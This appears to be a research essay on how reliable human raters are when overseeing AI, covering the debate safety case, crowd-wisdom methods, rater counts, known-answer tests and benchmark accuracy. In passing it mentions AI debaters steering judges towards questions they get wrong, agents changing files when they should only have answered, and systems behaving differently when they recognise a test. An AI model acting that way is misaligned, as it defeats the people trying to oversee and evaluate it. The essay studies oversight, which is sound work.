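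Bob's list of questions would be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, asking it about each question as it comes up, and resetting it every time. Researchers could test the copy on random questions from μ to check that it doesn't pick out too many. But the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid that.

### Ordinary questions and the ones debaters produce

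The value of ε is informative only if we know which questions it covers. Irving contrasts the questions people normally receive with those judges receive once debaters have learned to play well. Trained debaters might steer towards strange questions, most of which could be among the small fraction that people get wrong.

Suppose people are wrong about one ordinary question in 1,000. If debaters ask each kind of question at most k times as often as it ordinarily comes up, people will be wrong about at most k in 1,000 of the questions in debates. That limit is 1% when k is 10 but 100% when k is 1,000, at which point a low error rate on ordinary questions no longer guarantees a low one in debates.

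Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but they may not know the ordinary distribution of questions. Measuring errors on the debaters' questions is more relevant but harder, because it requires correct answers to odd questions. Developers would also have to repeat the measurement as training continued, since the questions could change again.

A reader of the post objected that an argument about a narrow subject may rely on only a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob could rewrite every answer that matters to it, and Alice would lose even when she was right. The reader also asked how an experiment could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers.

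In reply, the team suggested paying for better answers to a sample of questions, for example from larger groups with more expertise and time, and comparing ordinary judges' answers with those. This works only if the people giving the better answers don't share the ordinary judges' mistakes. The team also suggested raising ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lowering it slightly, though it admitted that this option "isn't amazing". That would find the largest error rate the system can tolerate while remaining useful, but people's real error rate could still be higher.

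### Is human judgement like Newtonian physics?

In the comments under the safety case, Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory and AI safety, similarly worried that debate might present judges with questions unlike any they had considered before. People handle such questions through philosophical reasoning, which is slow and often goes wrong.

Irving agreed with much of this. He suggested using people's judgements of familiar questions to check formal specifications, such as code and proofs, and then relying on those specifications for part of the less familiar work. Dai objected that formal theories in philosophy, such as decision theory, tend to look good at first but turn out to be flawed.

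Irving replied by defending formal theories with a comparison to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but still works across a huge range of cases. Dai applied the comparison to judges instead. He wrote that if a debate used Newtonian physics to settle every physics question, the results could be disastrous, especially if someone was trying to exploit the theory's errors. He also doubted that anyone could formally characterise where the philosophical theories are right, even though people can see particular cases where they fail.

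Irving thought people could know enough about the limits. Physicists, for example, know the energies and distances at which they have tested a theory. Debaters could therefore argue that a question lies outside the tested range, which should be easier than explaining the better theory that would answer it. The system would then decline to answer. This would limit what people could do with it, since the AI might know the better theory but people couldn't use it. Irving acknowledged that the plan fails if perfect answers are necessary, for example because AI systems are competing with one another. Dai still thought decision theory was much more confusing than the comparison with physics implied.

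Dai's objection seems stronger for human judgement than for physics, because physicists can measure how far they are from familiar conditions. Newton's formula for kinetic energy is off by less than 0.01% at 1% of the speed of light, and is about 19% too low at half the speed of light. Nobody can similarly measure how far a question lies outside a rater's competence. Irving's plan doesn't need a measurement that exact, but it does need some warning sign before the errors become serious.

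### Confidence follows the crowd

A rater's confidence is the most obvious candidate for predicting whether a judgement can be trusted. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Asher Koriat (2012) had people answer two-choice questions alone, then paired them without having them confer and used the more confident partner's answer to each question. This method was more accurate than the better partner alone on questions that most people got right, but less accurate on questions that most people got wrong.

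Koriat argues that people's confidence in an answer tracks how many other people would give it, whether or not it is true. People draw on much the same pool of facts and impressions when they answer a question. If most of what comes to mind supports one answer, a person feels sure of it, and other people will probably give the same answer for the same reason.

Confidence, agreement between raters and consistency over time may all reflect the same shared impressions. They help a developer when the common answer is usually right. But a rater who confidently gives the same answer twice and agrees with four colleagues may not have given three independent reasons to believe it.

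Recent results with AI-related tasks are only mildly encouraging. Xu and colleagues tested whether the confidence of raters in the majority predicted whether the majority was right. The raters' stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Rescaling the confidence improved the score to 0.222, which shows that it contained some information, but a developer would need a separate set of questions with known answers to do the rescaling.

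Shi and colleagues measured how well agreement among three raters separated right answers from wrong ones. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement scored 0.64, while Claude Sonnet's stated confidence in its own answers scored 0.73.

Repeat ratings can only set a minimum for a rater's error rate. If a rater judges each item twice and changes their yes-or-no verdict on 18% of items, at least 9% of all their verdicts are wrong.

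### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Sometimes a minority knows the truth and also knows that most people don't. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) used this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They asked people to answer a question and predict how others would answer it, then chose the answer that was more popular than predicted.

One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 65% of people answer "yes", and the average prediction is that 75% will. "No" then gets 35% of the votes when people expected 25%, so the method picks "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. People who know that also know why others would choose Philadelphia, while people who choose Philadelphia mostly expect everyone to agree with them.

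Across 490 questions on subjects including state capitals, art prices and skin lesions, the method made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. Developers could easily try it by asking raters what share of their colleagues would approve an output. A rater who recognises an invented quotation may well realise that most others won't check it.

The method can't help when no rater knows the answer. It may also fail if the people who spot a mistake assume that everybody else will spot it too.

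### How many raters are enough?

If a developer can't tell which individual verdicts to trust, hiring more raters may still make the majority trustworthy. When raters judge yes-or-no questions independently, the number needed depends heavily on how good each one is:

| How often one rater is right | Raters needed for the majority to be right 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 80% | 7 |
| 70% | 15 |
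| 60% | About 65 |
| 55% | About 270 |

Real raters make some of the same mistakes, so these numbers are too low. On SafeAgentBench, where people decide whether a household robot should carry out a task, Shi and colleagues found that one rater was right 82.9% of the time. If three such raters made mistakes independently, their majority would be right 92% of the time, but it was right only 84.7% of the time. Using three raters helped much more on CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, where accuracy rose from 60% to 71%. On AttuneBench, where people guess which of two replies a stranger preferred, the majority was right slightly less often than one rater (46.1% compared with 47.0%).

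For numerical scores, the useful quantity is how many independent raters a group is worth. If n equally noisy raters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, five raters are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones and 25 are equivalent to 3.0, and adding more never raises the total above 3.3. A developer who adds 20 such raters to an existing five therefore gains the equivalent of less than one independent rater.

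Developers need known answers to measure this correlation, since agreement between raters doesn't reveal it.

### Testing raters on known answers

A more direct approach is to mix questions with known answers into raters' ordinary work. Suppose a rater judges 300 such questions without a mistake. If their true error rate were e, the chance of this would be (1 − e)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when e is about 1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rater's error rate on questions of this kind is no higher than about 1%.

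| Known items judged without a mistake | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single mistake in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Small tests can therefore identify terrible raters but not excellent ones. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person checked three AI judges on ten runs each. The researchers intended only to detect serious problems, and said that ten runs per judge were too few to establish a precise error rate.

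One of the judges, which looked for AI agents that changed files when they should only have answered a question, agreed with the person on only seven of the ten runs. The rubric counted any change, but the person ignored changes they considered immaterial, so the researchers blamed the person, not the AI judge. When a rater fails a known-answer test, the developer should likewise check whether the rater, the instructions or the supposed answer was at fault.

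Raters also shouldn't be able to recognise the test items. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos without help, and then saw an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that some scores had been changed. Because the experts had already scored the videos alone, the researchers could see how the AI's scores affected them. But a changed score is certain to be wrong only if the original was about right.

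The bigger limitation is that the measured error rate applies only to "items of this kind", which is a smaller-scale version of Irving's problem with ε. Suppose 90% of a rater's work resembles the test items and their error rate there is 1%. If they are wrong about 40% of the rest, their overall error rate is 4.9%. If a new model makes the unfamiliar items half of the work, the overall rate rises to 20.5%.

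Even realistic test items can be a biased sample. In the Web of Lies test, Xu and colleagues counted a conversation as deceptive only if the assistant had talked its user out of a correct answer or made the user much less confident in it. They took the harmless conversations from honest assistants. Raters' accuracy on this test therefore measures how well they recognise deception that worked, not how often they would notice a clumsier attempt or one that failed at first but would have succeeded later.

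### Comparing the predictions with the results

Known answers are expensive, so it would help if a developer could estimate reliability from the type of task. The evidence on human judgement suggests asking about four things:

- **Feedback:** have people like these raters practised on similar questions and found out whether they were right?
- **Closeness:** does the answer depend only on things that are present or about to happen?
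- **Fixed rule:** does a measurement, a count or some other rule settle the answer in advance?
- **Checking:** can the rater confirm the answer with what they have?

The table scores the eight datasets used by Shi and colleagues from 0 (no) to 2 (yes) on each question. It is an illustration, not a fitted model. The scores are rough judgements made after the results were known, and another person could reasonably score several of them differently.

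| Dataset | Feedback | Closeness | Fixed rule | Checking | Total | Majority of three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench (household robots) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 84.7% |
| FACTS Search (factual questions) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 80.4% |
| CulturalBench (cultural knowledge) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 71.2% |
| SHADE-Arena (suspicious agents) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 61.0% |
| Liar's Bench (deceptive messages) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 46.9% |
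| AttuneBench (a stranger's preference) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 46.1% |
| BBEH-Safety (reasoning problems) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 39.9% |
| Difference Awareness (bias and fairness) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 37.9% |

People did best on the three datasets with the highest totals. Feedback seems to be the most useful of the four. People often see what happens when someone leaves a pan on a hot stove, but they rarely learn whether a stranger's message was a lie.

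The predictions fail for BBEH-Safety and Difference Awareness, which have middling totals but the lowest accuracy. Their answers follow from logic, laws or medical sources, but this helps little if the rater can't do the logic or doesn't know the sources. The four questions leave out whether the rater has the necessary knowledge and skill. The percentages also aren't strictly comparable, because a guess will be right half the time on a question with two options and almost never on an open factual question.

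Results from Xu and colleagues show a similar pattern. Majorities did well on short factual questions (81.7%) and on spotting an AI tutor's attempts at manipulation (83.3%), but badly on reasoning puzzles (29.7%), even though the puzzles have definite answers. So a fixed rule for judging answers helps little in predicting whether raters will be reliable, unless they can apply the rule.

Closeness hardly varies across the eight datasets in the table, so they can't properly test whether it matters. People did no better than chance on Liar's Bench and AttuneBench, even though neither involves anything remote, which suggests that closeness isn't enough to make judgements reliable. None of the datasets asks about consequences years away. Researchers need correct answers before they can score anyone, and this tends to exclude the remote questions on which people should do worst. A developer looking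 only at such tests could easily conclude that causal distance doesn't matter.

Any description of a task is also limited in what it can predict, since accuracy on SHADE-Arena differed so much between these two studies. Shi and colleagues' content rules for choosing between people and AI failed, which is another reason to test the four questions on new raters before trusting them.

### Five outputs

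With those reservations, a developer can ask the same four questions about work that an AI system might hand to a rater:

| Output | Feedback | Closeness | Fixed rule | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A household sum | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| A summary of a page the rater has | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Code with tests | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Advice about pensions over ten years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
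| An assessment that an AI system is safe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A rater who redoes the sum should nearly always judge it correctly, at least until there are thousands of sums to check.

A person can also judge the summary fairly reliably by comparing each sentence with the page. Omissions are harder to catch, because the rater has to read the page and decide what matters before looking at the summary. A longer source would make it harder to check sentences and to spot omissions. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the majority answer was correct for only 61.1% of questions about long texts, although people had access to the text.

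For code, the score of 2 under "fixed rule" applies only to whether the tests pass. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed. A programmer who runs the code on unusual inputs can find some of the remaining bugs. The scores for feedback and closeness are lower because it is harder to judge whether the code will be easy to maintain.

The pension advice scores zero as a whole, but a rater can check its arithmetic, its quotations and its account of what happened when other countries tried similar reforms. These checks can show that the advice is bad. Even if it passes them all, the rater has little basis for judging confidently whether it will work.

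The safety assessment gets its one point because some of the evidence will be measurements, such as how often a system refused dangerous requests. People can check whether researchers counted the refusals correctly. But they also have to judge whether the tests resemble real use, whether several results depend on the same mistaken assumption, and whether the system behaved differently because it recognised a test. For a system trained by debate, someone must also judge whether ε is small enough on the questions the debaters now produce, without a set of known answers to check against.
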